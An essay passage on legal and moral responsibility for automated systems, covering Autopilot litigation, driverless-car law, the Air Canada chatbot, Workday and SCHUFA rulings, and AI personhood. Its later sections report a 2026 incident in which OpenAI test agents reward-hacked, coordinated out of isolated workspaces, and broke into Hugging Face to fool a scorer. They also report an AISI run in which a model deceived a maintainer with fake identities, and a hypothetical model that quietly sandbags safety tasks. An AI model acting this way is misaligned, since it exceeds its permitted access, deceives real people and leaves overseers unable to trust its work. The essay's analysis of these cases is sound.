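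The victims' lawyers did not deny that McGee had been negligent, but they argued that Tesla had enabled his negligence by allowing Autopilot on small roads it was not designed for and by keeping it on when drivers showed signs of distraction. According to Fortune (2025), they also said the data showed that the car had detected the Chevrolet but failed to warn him. They objected to the name "Autopilot" as well, since other carmakers used terms like "driver assist". McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much", according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025).

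Tesla replied that its warnings told drivers to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel. It also said McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. If so, he had more influence over his car's speed than Vasquez had over hers until she intervened. The jury still gave Tesla a third of the responsibility. A company that encourages people to rely on its product can share the blame when they rely on it too much, even if it warns them not to.

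Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby. The Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

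Even if the verdict stands, the amount Tesla owes is in dispute. Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. The victims' side says the limit is three times all the compensation, or $387 million, well above the $200 million in punitive damages the jury awarded.

In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, objects to punishing Tesla at all when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But a party's share of the fault doesn't settle how badly it behaved. A landlord who knowingly keeps a fire exit locked may deserve punishment even if an arsonist is more to blame for the deaths. Tesla's better argument is that its conduct did not amount to "reckless disregard for human life", which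 it says Florida law requires for punitive damages.

### When nobody is in the driver's seat

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, where Vasquez and McGee sat, and traffic law in most places was written for human drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a taxi run by Waymo, Google's sister company, after it made an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because the taxi had no driver.

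California has since changed this. Under Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which in California includes a company that installs driving software in someone else's cars. The notice goes on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit, but it is not itself a fine. This is accountability more than liability, since the company answers to a regulator that can stop it from operating. California has no special rule about who pays for injuries, so victims sue under the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. The company must show it can cover $5 million in damages.

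Losing its permit is a serious threat to a driverless-car company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because, the state said, the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine for the report rather than for the car's driving.

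Great Britain has gone further in deciding beforehand who is responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every car approved as self-driving must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. That person becomes responsible again only after the car has asked them to take over and given them time to do so. When a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

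An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove what was wrong with the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The British rules are close to a legal ban on moral crumple zones for people who use approved cars. They would not have protected Vasquez, because someone testing an unapproved car still counts as its driver. They also don't protect other people on the road from being blamed. Elish points out that Google blamed human drivers for nearly all of its test cars' early accidents, many of which were rear-end collisions. The cars may have braked or hesitated in ways that the drivers behind them did not expect. Of the 37 crashes and incidents Uber recorded before Tempe, 25 were also rear-end collisions.

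### Can delegating be the more responsible choice?

If software drives more safely than people do, insisting on a human driver means accepting avoidable deaths and injuries. The best evidence that it does comes from Waymo. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars' crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same areas and counted crashes regardless of fault, which partly answers the worry about rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

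The 85% figure is uncertain because serious crashes are rare. The data are consistent with anything from about 40% to 99%, though even 40% would be a large improvement. The study is too small to show much about deaths alone. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would be involved in only about 0.7 deaths over the study's 56.7 million miles. Waymo's researchers also had to estimate how many human crashes never reach the police, and a company studying its own product has an obvious interest in a good result. But American companies must report serious crashes involving their self-driving cars to the federal government, so outsiders can check Waymo's count.

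I think this is a strong argument for letting Waymo's cars drive in the places where they have been tested. It doesn't support Uber's 2018 test car, whose emergency braking was in some respects worse than that of the ordinary Volvo it replaced. It also doesn't apply well to the Patriot or Lavender. Cars crash in public, police and insurers record most serious collisions, and everyone agrees that crashes are bad. Nobody has a comparable count of how often targeting software picks the wrong man, or how often people would have picked him without it.

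A company whose cars have a good average safety record is still responsible for particular failures. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights. A human driver who does this endangers the children at one bus stop, but Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so they can repeat the mistake wherever they meet a school bus, and only Waymo can correct it.

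## Courts on chatbots, hiring software and credit scores

Britain's law on self-driving cars specifies in advance who is responsible for the car's decisions, but most automated decisions happen in offices, and few laws do the same for them. When such a decision harms somebody, a court has to apply older law to the software, and the company involved often argues about what the software is. Courts have heard this argument about an airline's chatbot, a system that screens job applicants, and a credit score.

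### An airline and its chatbot

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy, explained on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, excluded claims made after travel.

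An Air Canada employee admitted that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered Moffatt a $200 coupon. Moffatt declined it. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt $812.02 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, paraphrased this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable. He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether a customer read it on a fixed page or in a chat.

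The airline's better argument was that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

Air Canada would probably have lost even if Rivers had agreed that the chatbot was an agent. If a call-centre clerk had carelessly given the same answer, the airline would normally have been liable as the clerk's employer. Its defence would have worked only if the chatbot was more independent than the airline's own staff.

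The ruling follows much older law. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a lawyer's commentary on the case (Sookman, 2024), notes that in 1972 an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed. Sookman's textbook, which courts in British Columbia and Hong Kong have relied on, describes "an electronic agent" as a tool of the person who uses it. So lawyers were calling the same program both an agent and a tool long before Harari contrasted the two words.

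Moffatt's case settles less about AI than its fame suggests. Sookman later added that, according to the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, Air Canada had not used AI to build the chatbot. The tribunal had to find that the airline had been careless, which was easy because Air Canada gave it no information about the chatbot. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might persuade another court that it took reasonable care, and the customer could then lose even if nobody doubted that the chatbot was the company's.

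### What makes someone a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. Suppose a gallery asks a buyer called Mara to bid up to £5,000 for a painting. Her *actual authority* is what the gallery has told her she may do. If she agrees on a price of £4,800, the gallery owes the seller that amount and she normally owes nothing.

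Mara may also have *apparent authority*, which depends on what the gallery has led other people to believe. If the gallery has told the seller that she buys for it, and then privately lowers her limit to £3,000, it still has to pay the £4,800. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them carefully.

The agent has duties too. Mara must follow the gallery's instructions, act with care and put its interests before her own. If she takes a bribe from the seller, the gallery can sue her. If she lies to the seller about the painting, the seller can sue both her and the gallery.

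The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, allows software, which it calls "electronic agents", to form contracts that no human has reviewed. But a program cannot agree to act for somebody, owe them loyalty or pay compensation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, therefore concludes that a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal, and treats it as an instrument of the person who uses it.

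Treating software as a legal agent could help or harm the people it injures. It would help customers who are misled by a chatbot, as Moffatt was, if courts judged the chatbot's answer as they would judge a clerk's, because the company could not avoid liability by showing that it had tested the chatbot carefully. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose something close to this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They want the law to apply objective standards of conduct to AI and to hold the people and companies who use it responsible.

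But agency law also gives principals defences. A brewery is not usually liable if its delivery driver robs a shop on his day off, because robbery is not part of his job. A company whose software did something outrageous might similarly argue that the software had gone beyond its job. This defence makes some sense for a driver, because the shop can sue him and a court can imprison him. If it succeeded for software, the victim would have nobody to sue.

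### When the vendor becomes the agent

Derek Mobley, a Black American over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the companies that use its software to receive and screen job applications. By his account, he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at these companies, and every one rejected him. He applied for one customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50.

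American laws against discrimination in hiring mostly bind employers, and Workday was not the company doing the hiring. But those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Before ruling on whether this definition covered Workday, Judge Rita Lin asked both sides in a *Notice of Questions* (2024) whether Mobley had alleged enough to show that the tools took an active part in the decision, "rather than simply automating criteria preset by employers". The same distinction separates the Patriot, which applied criteria that programmers had written, from a drone that has learned to recognise its targets.

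In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), a July order of the federal district court in San Francisco, Lin let the main claims go ahead. She held that a company can be an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a traditional employer function, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet has no part in determining whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools recommend some candidates and reject others.

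In this reasoning, the legal agent is the company, Workday, which can owe duties and pay damages. The software's behaviour is evidence of which function Workday took over. Lin added that it makes no difference whether a vendor uses AI or people reading CVs to perform that function.

Lin explained the need for this rule with a hypothetical case. A vendor sells employers a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers don't know this, so they are not discriminating intentionally. If the law could not reach the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a legal version of Sparrow's responsibility gap, and Lin closed it by looking to the vendor rather than blaming the tool.

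In this case, more organisations may be liable when the software does more of the deciding, which is the opposite of what people who fear responsibility gaps would expect. The employer alone is likely to be liable if the software only applies the employer's rule, but the vendor may be liable too if the software evaluates the applicants itself.

Lin's order did not find that Workday had discriminated. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. She dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency. In June 2026 she allowed most of the newer claims to proceed, including one that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday replied that its tools consider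 only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claims in the case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse permission for wider class actions. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, and that a court would therefore have to judge job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. This is a serious point if recruiters do work differently from one another. One may read all 300 applications for a job and ignore the software's ranking, while another reads only the top 20. In the second case, the ranking has ruled out the other 280 applicants, even if the software's code doesn't reject anyone.

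Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This shows that a rejection alone is poor evidence that the software caused it. It doesn't show that the features made no difference, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Testing that would require comparing how often similar applicants got interviews with and without the features.

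Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### A score that is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that uses personal data to estimate how likely people are to repay a debt, and sells the estimates to lenders. Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* summarises how a dispute about one such score reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. A consumer whose credit application had failed because of the score asked SCHUFA to explain how the score worked and to erase data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret.

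Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because it supplied a score and the lender decided how to use it.

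The Court rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, according to PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies*. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan to someone whose score was too low.

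Suppose 200 people with low scores apply to a bank. If its staff refuse 196 of them, the score has in effect determined the outcome. If the staff read payslips and bank statements and lend to 90 of the 200, the score is one piece of evidence among several. The Court gave no percentage, so a bank whose practice falls between these two can't be sure whether the score counts as the decision.

The Court reasoned mainly that if only the bank had made a decision, the consumer could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA would have known but would have had no duty to explain. In February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a formula alone is not enough. The applicant in that case had been refused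 a mobile phone contract worth about ten euros a month because of a credit check.

The Israeli military's description of Lavender as a database resembles SCHUFA's defence. The GDPR does not govern how armies choose targets, but the Court's test of how strongly people rely on a score fits the dispute about Lavender well, because it depends on what the human step changed rather than whether there was one.

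Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) summarizes the ruling's main point in its title. This sense of "decide" is very broad, and even a simple formula with ten fixed weights could count as deciding. The Court located the decision in SCHUFA's process and imposed the legal duties on SCHUFA, without needing to ask whether the formula was an agent. It sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to determine whether an exception in German law allowed the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

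### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 22 applies only to decisions that rest *solely* on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person who approves everything. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates what that person must be able to do. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and most credit scoring of individuals, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, an overseer must be able to:

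- understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions,
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse it, and
- stop the system safely.

The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

In 2026 the EU postponed the duty, which was due to start on 2 August that year. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as hiring and credit software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

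An overseer can have the authority to override a system without knowing when to use it. Schmitz and Bryson propose a more demanding condition for public offices: people whose work AI assists must be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. A loan officer who can reverse any score but sees only the score does not meet that condition. To check the score, he also needs the applicant's payslips and enough time to read them.

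### Should an AI be a legal person?

Air Canada's argument would have required the chatbot to be a legal person, since only a person can be liable. At Davos, Harari asked whether countries will make AIs legal persons. He pointed out that the law already recognises companies, some rivers and some Hindu gods as persons, but that human managers or trustees have always made decisions for them. An AI could instead manage its own bank account or bring its own lawsuits.

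In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign to solve particular problems. They think lawmakers can assign these rights and duties separately. For example, a court could penalise an AI that has no right to vote, which they call "sanctionability without suffrage". The AI would also need an address, such as an entry in a public register, so that people with a claim against it could find it.

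Leibo and colleagues give the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017, as an example of rights without a mind. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have duties to care for it, but does not assume that it is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine that a family might one day feel similar duties towards an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and videos.

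Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, legal agency and moral agency. He uses "legal agency" to mean the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions, which is broader than acting for a principal. He thinks it unlikely that any AI is a moral agent. The table applies these distinctions to several cases and simplifies the law.

| | Can have rights | Can create rights and duties by acting | Can be made to pay | Can deserve blame |
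|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn baby | Yes | No | Hardly ever | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes, through its officers | Yes | Disputed |
| Whanganui River | Yes | Only through its guardians | In principle, through its guardians | No |
| Ship under arrest | No | No | Yes, up to its value | No |
| AI agent today | No | Only on behalf of its user | No | No, on most views |

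Fourie would consider legal agency only for a very capable system whose behaviour nobody could adequately trace to a human decision, and only in addition to the responsibility of its developers, owners and users. He leaves open how anyone would punish such a system, and whether the penalty would fall on the company behind it. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, imagines the law treating AI agents first as artefacts, then like minors and only later as responsible individuals. But software, unlike a minor growing up, could become more capable without coming to own things or fear losing them.

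Critics mainly object that companies would use AI persons to avoid liability. Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this argument in 2017. Suppose a trading firm registers its AI trader as a person and gives it $100,000. The AI makes the firm large profits for three years, then makes an unlawful trade that costs others $5 million. If only the AI is liable, the victims recover 2% of their losses and the firm keeps its profits.

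Firms can already try to avoid liability by using a subsidiary that has too little money to pay damages, and courts sometimes make the parent company pay. A subsidiary, though, normally has human directors or managers who can lose their jobs or go to prison. Lawmakers could require AI systems that are legal persons to carry insurance, and keep the firm liable too. But a victim who can sue the firm gains little from being able to sue its software as well.

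The best case for a limited status is therefore the one Leibo and colleagues start from, an AI that keeps running when nobody can find an owner. Even there, their comparison with arresting a ship is weak in one respect, because a ship is valuable and can be in only one harbour at a time. A court could seize one copy of a program while others kept running elsewhere, so seizing the AI's money would probably achieve more than seizing its code.

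Lawmakers have mostly opposed legal personhood for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not take up the idea. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny personhood to AI. Utah's law also excludes plants, bodies of water and the weather, so a river there could not be made a legal person, as the Whanganui River was in New Zealand. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI from marrying, owning property or running a company, and would hold its owners and developers liable for harm it causes.

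These bans may be easier to get round than they look. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law would let somebody set up a company, put software in charge of it and then withdraw, so that the software would control a legal person without being one. The bans also do little about the transfer of power that worries Harari, because a scoring system can turn down thousands of borrowers without owning anything or having legal rights.

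Courts have so far been able to make organisations answer for software without deciding what kind of agent it is, if any. Rivers treated a chatbot as part of a website, Lin asked which job employers had handed to a vendor, and the EU Court asked how heavily lenders relied on a credit score. Lin came closest to the philosophers' question, but she only needed to know whether software took part in choosing, not whether it had beliefs or could understand a reproach. Each case also involved a company with an address and money, as does California's lawsuit over a break-in by AI agents, which names their developer, OpenAI, as the defendant.

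## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company's staff had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

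OpenAI's models chose a victim nobody had given them, which makes this the strongest case yet for calling AI an agent. AlphaGo chose only among moves the rules of Go allowed, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia chose only among objects near a place soldiers had picked.

### What the agents did

The models were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, a model receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counted as a failure. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model with its own task and a workspace that was supposed to be isolated.

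Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later counted 198 out of 898 that no model had ever solved. While looking for other ways to pass, agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced by the AI evaluation organisation METR with Redwood Research, is the fullest account of what followed. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

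Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained each flag. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some thought that Hugging Face's servers might hold useful information about it. About 700 agents joined the attack between 11 and 13 July. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

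The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never set up. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out at the start.

### Why they joined

METR looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them.

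METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". These findings count against Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would mean manipulating a real person. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did.

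The percentages are rough because three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several of its mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The messages written by the agents being tested are better evidence than the percentages, and they show plainly that many of these agents knew they were breaking the rules of the test.

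### What OpenAI assigned and what it did not

KQED wrote that the models were told to hack but "not told to leave the building". The table separates what OpenAI decided from what it left open or tried to prevent.

| Matter | Who settled it |
|---|---|
| The goal of passing a hacking test | OpenAI |
| The rule to use only the specified flaw | OpenAI, but the agents disregarded it |
| How long each agent could keep trying | OpenAI |
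| Cooperation among agents with separate tasks | The agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart |
| The plan to fool the scorer | The agents |
| The choice of Hugging Face as a target | The agents |

Harari argued that Facebook set its algorithm a goal but not the means. His argument is stronger for OpenAI's agents, because Facebook's algorithm could only rank posts people had already written, whereas these agents made a plan with several steps and divided the work among themselves.

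Most of the plan consisted of instrumental goals, which are goals adopted to serve another goal. For example, a student who wants to become a doctor needs to pass chemistry, so she looks for a quiet place to study, though she may not care about quiet for its own sake. Similarly, the agents wanted to pass the test, so they tried to fool the scorer. To do that, they needed to know how it worked, and they broke into Hugging Face to find out.

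Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that certain instrumental goals would help with almost any final goal, so very different AI systems might adopt them. Money, computing power and access are useful for both curing a disease and winning at chess. Consistent with this, 66 of METR's 100 agents mentioned getting shared infrastructure or credentials.

Self-preservation, which is also on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists, fits the agents' behavior less well. Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs and make them fail their tasks, because the results might help other agents. One reasoned that its own chances were already near zero, so the sacrifice was "rational". An agent in that position loses little by helping, but helping does not bring it closer to passing its own test. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work in teams,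 and they carried the habit over to agents they were supposed to have no contact with.

### A false identity in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own test in late July, described in its *Incident Report*. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In ten runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that were outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious, which Fourie recounts, Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

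Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Faulty instructions had made the challenge look impossible in some runs, but the model sometimes acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve it properly. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and hadn't told it to leave the public alone. AISI can't say for certain when the model understood that the people it was writing to were real.

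AISI calls the deception a "by-product" of pursuing the task, and OpenAI uses the same word for its models' actions. The word is misleading because the false identities and the attack on Hugging Face were means to an end. If a burglar breaks a window to get into a house and the noise wakes a dog, waking the dog is a by-product, but breaking the window is a means because he needed it open.

### Acting on a mistake

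The agents' mistake about the scorer is good evidence that they were intentional agents, not just agents in the thin sense. They already had what they needed to pass, so their goal and the actual facts don't explain the attack. An explanation also has to include what they took to be true. People normally explain each other's actions this way. For example, a man runs for a train that has already left because he believes it is still at the platform.

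The agents' expectation comes close to meeting the test for beliefs that Dung adopts, which is whether a system's information has some structure, responds to evidence and can serve different goals. The agents took the expectation from a research paper, combined it with what other agents told them, and changed several different plans because of it. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flags, so that the scorer would have no reason to disqualify them. Acting on an error isn't enough by itself to show belief, since a thermostat with a faulty sensor also does so when it heats a warm room. But a thermostat can do only one thing with its reading.

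The agents could have done all of this without being conscious, and doing it doesn't make them moral agents. They could write that an act was unethical, but may not have understood why it mattered to the people at Hugging Face.

### The case that nothing new happened

OpenAI's own report supports a less dramatic reading, that the behaviour came from training and a badly bounded test. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a reward more likely, including behaviour its designers did not want. Computer scientists call it reward hacking when a system earns the reward without doing the job as intended. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit, so training reinforced the cheating. Cheating and probing of off-limits systems became more common over the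 training that led to the model behind most of the attack.

The test brought these habits out by including impossible tasks, running some agents for days, and leaving out safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, because the aim was to measure what the models could do at their most capable. The 22% of tasks that had never been solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the test when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

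METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for this explanation. The explanation is plausible and not especially flattering to OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the agents decided nothing. Training also explains why AlphaGo played move 37, yet AlphaGo still selected that move, just as a man whose uncles taught him to steal still plans his own burglaries.

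The deflationary reading is more persuasive against Harari's comparison with Vortigern's mercenaries, who had their own goal of taking the land. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, or helping other agents pass it. They broke OpenAI's limits without forming a competing goal of their own. This distinction made little difference to Hugging Face, since the agents' limited aim did not make its servers any safer.

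### When the stated purpose changes the work

OpenAI's agents pursued their goal too persistently. A model that quietly did worse work because of the work's purpose would be harder to explain as a tool. In a hypothetical case, researchers give a model two sets of equally difficult coding tasks and tell it that one set will help make AI more capable and the other will help make it safer. The model completes fewer of the safety tasks and does not mention that it is doing worse work.

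Suppose also that the model's written reasoning contains ethical doubts more often when its work is poor. Some safety research involves tasks that sound bad out of context, such as teaching a model to evade its monitors so that researchers can improve the monitors. If the model refused such a task openly, the researchers would at least know to do it another way.

The imagined model does worse on comparable work when the purpose changes, much as a carpenter might do sloppy work on a gallows. Someone who regards AI as a tool might call this a defect, since a saw can cut pine well and oak badly. But the saw's performance depends on the wood, not on what the carpenter is building.

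A defender of the tool view can reply that a language model works on text, and the stated purpose is part of that text, so it is part of the material the tool works on. Changing the wording of a request often changes a model's answers in ways that have nothing to do with ethics. Some quirk in training could have caused both the doubts and the poor work, and an association between the two can't rule this out. A better test would be to remove the doubts while leaving the rest of the task unchanged, for example by convincing the model that the research was harmless, and check whether its work improved.

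The reply keeps the word "tool" but loses most of the reassurance the word offered, because Harari defines a tool as something under its user's full control. If nobody noticed the poor work, a researcher using this model could conclude that an idea had failed when the model had not tried it properly. Unlike someone using a saw, the user of such a system has to consider whether it approves of the task, whatever the system is called.

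Such doubts also would not show that the model was a moral agent. In July, models wrote down ethical objections to the Hugging Face attack and mostly carried on. The imagined model also carries on, but does the job badly. If a person's objections sometimes stopped her, sometimes didn't, and sometimes made her quietly do the job badly, it would be hard to trust her or to tell how well she understood her own objections.

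### What OpenAI had reason to expect

OpenAI presents the break-in as unintended and as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It also admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its own timeline shows how many there were:

- In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around 26 May.
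- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took it offline and blocked the route the agents had used.
- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate.

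OpenAI's best defence is that it fixed the flaw it knew about, and the agents then exploited a different one that nobody had known about. The people responsible for handling incidents had also not grasped the significance of the messages. This may excuse them, but it is a poor excuse for the company, since some of its staff had seen the messages weeks before.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, explains that Bonta accuses OpenAI of choosing to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it should have known was flawed, without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public. According to Xinhua, the complaint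 alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The suit relies on two laws. One forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, with a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The other concerns public nuisance, meaning interference with rights a whole community shares, and is better known from cases about polluted rivers. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

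How foreseeable the attack was depends on how specifically one describes it. After 5 July, OpenAI could predict fairly confidently that some agents with impossible tasks would try to get out of their workspaces, though nobody could have predicted that agents would break into Hugging Face on 11 July to learn about a scorer. The commander in the invented example of 500 strikes was in the same position. Bonta only has to show that the attack was foreseeable under the broader description. He doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted it, or say what kind of agent carried it out.

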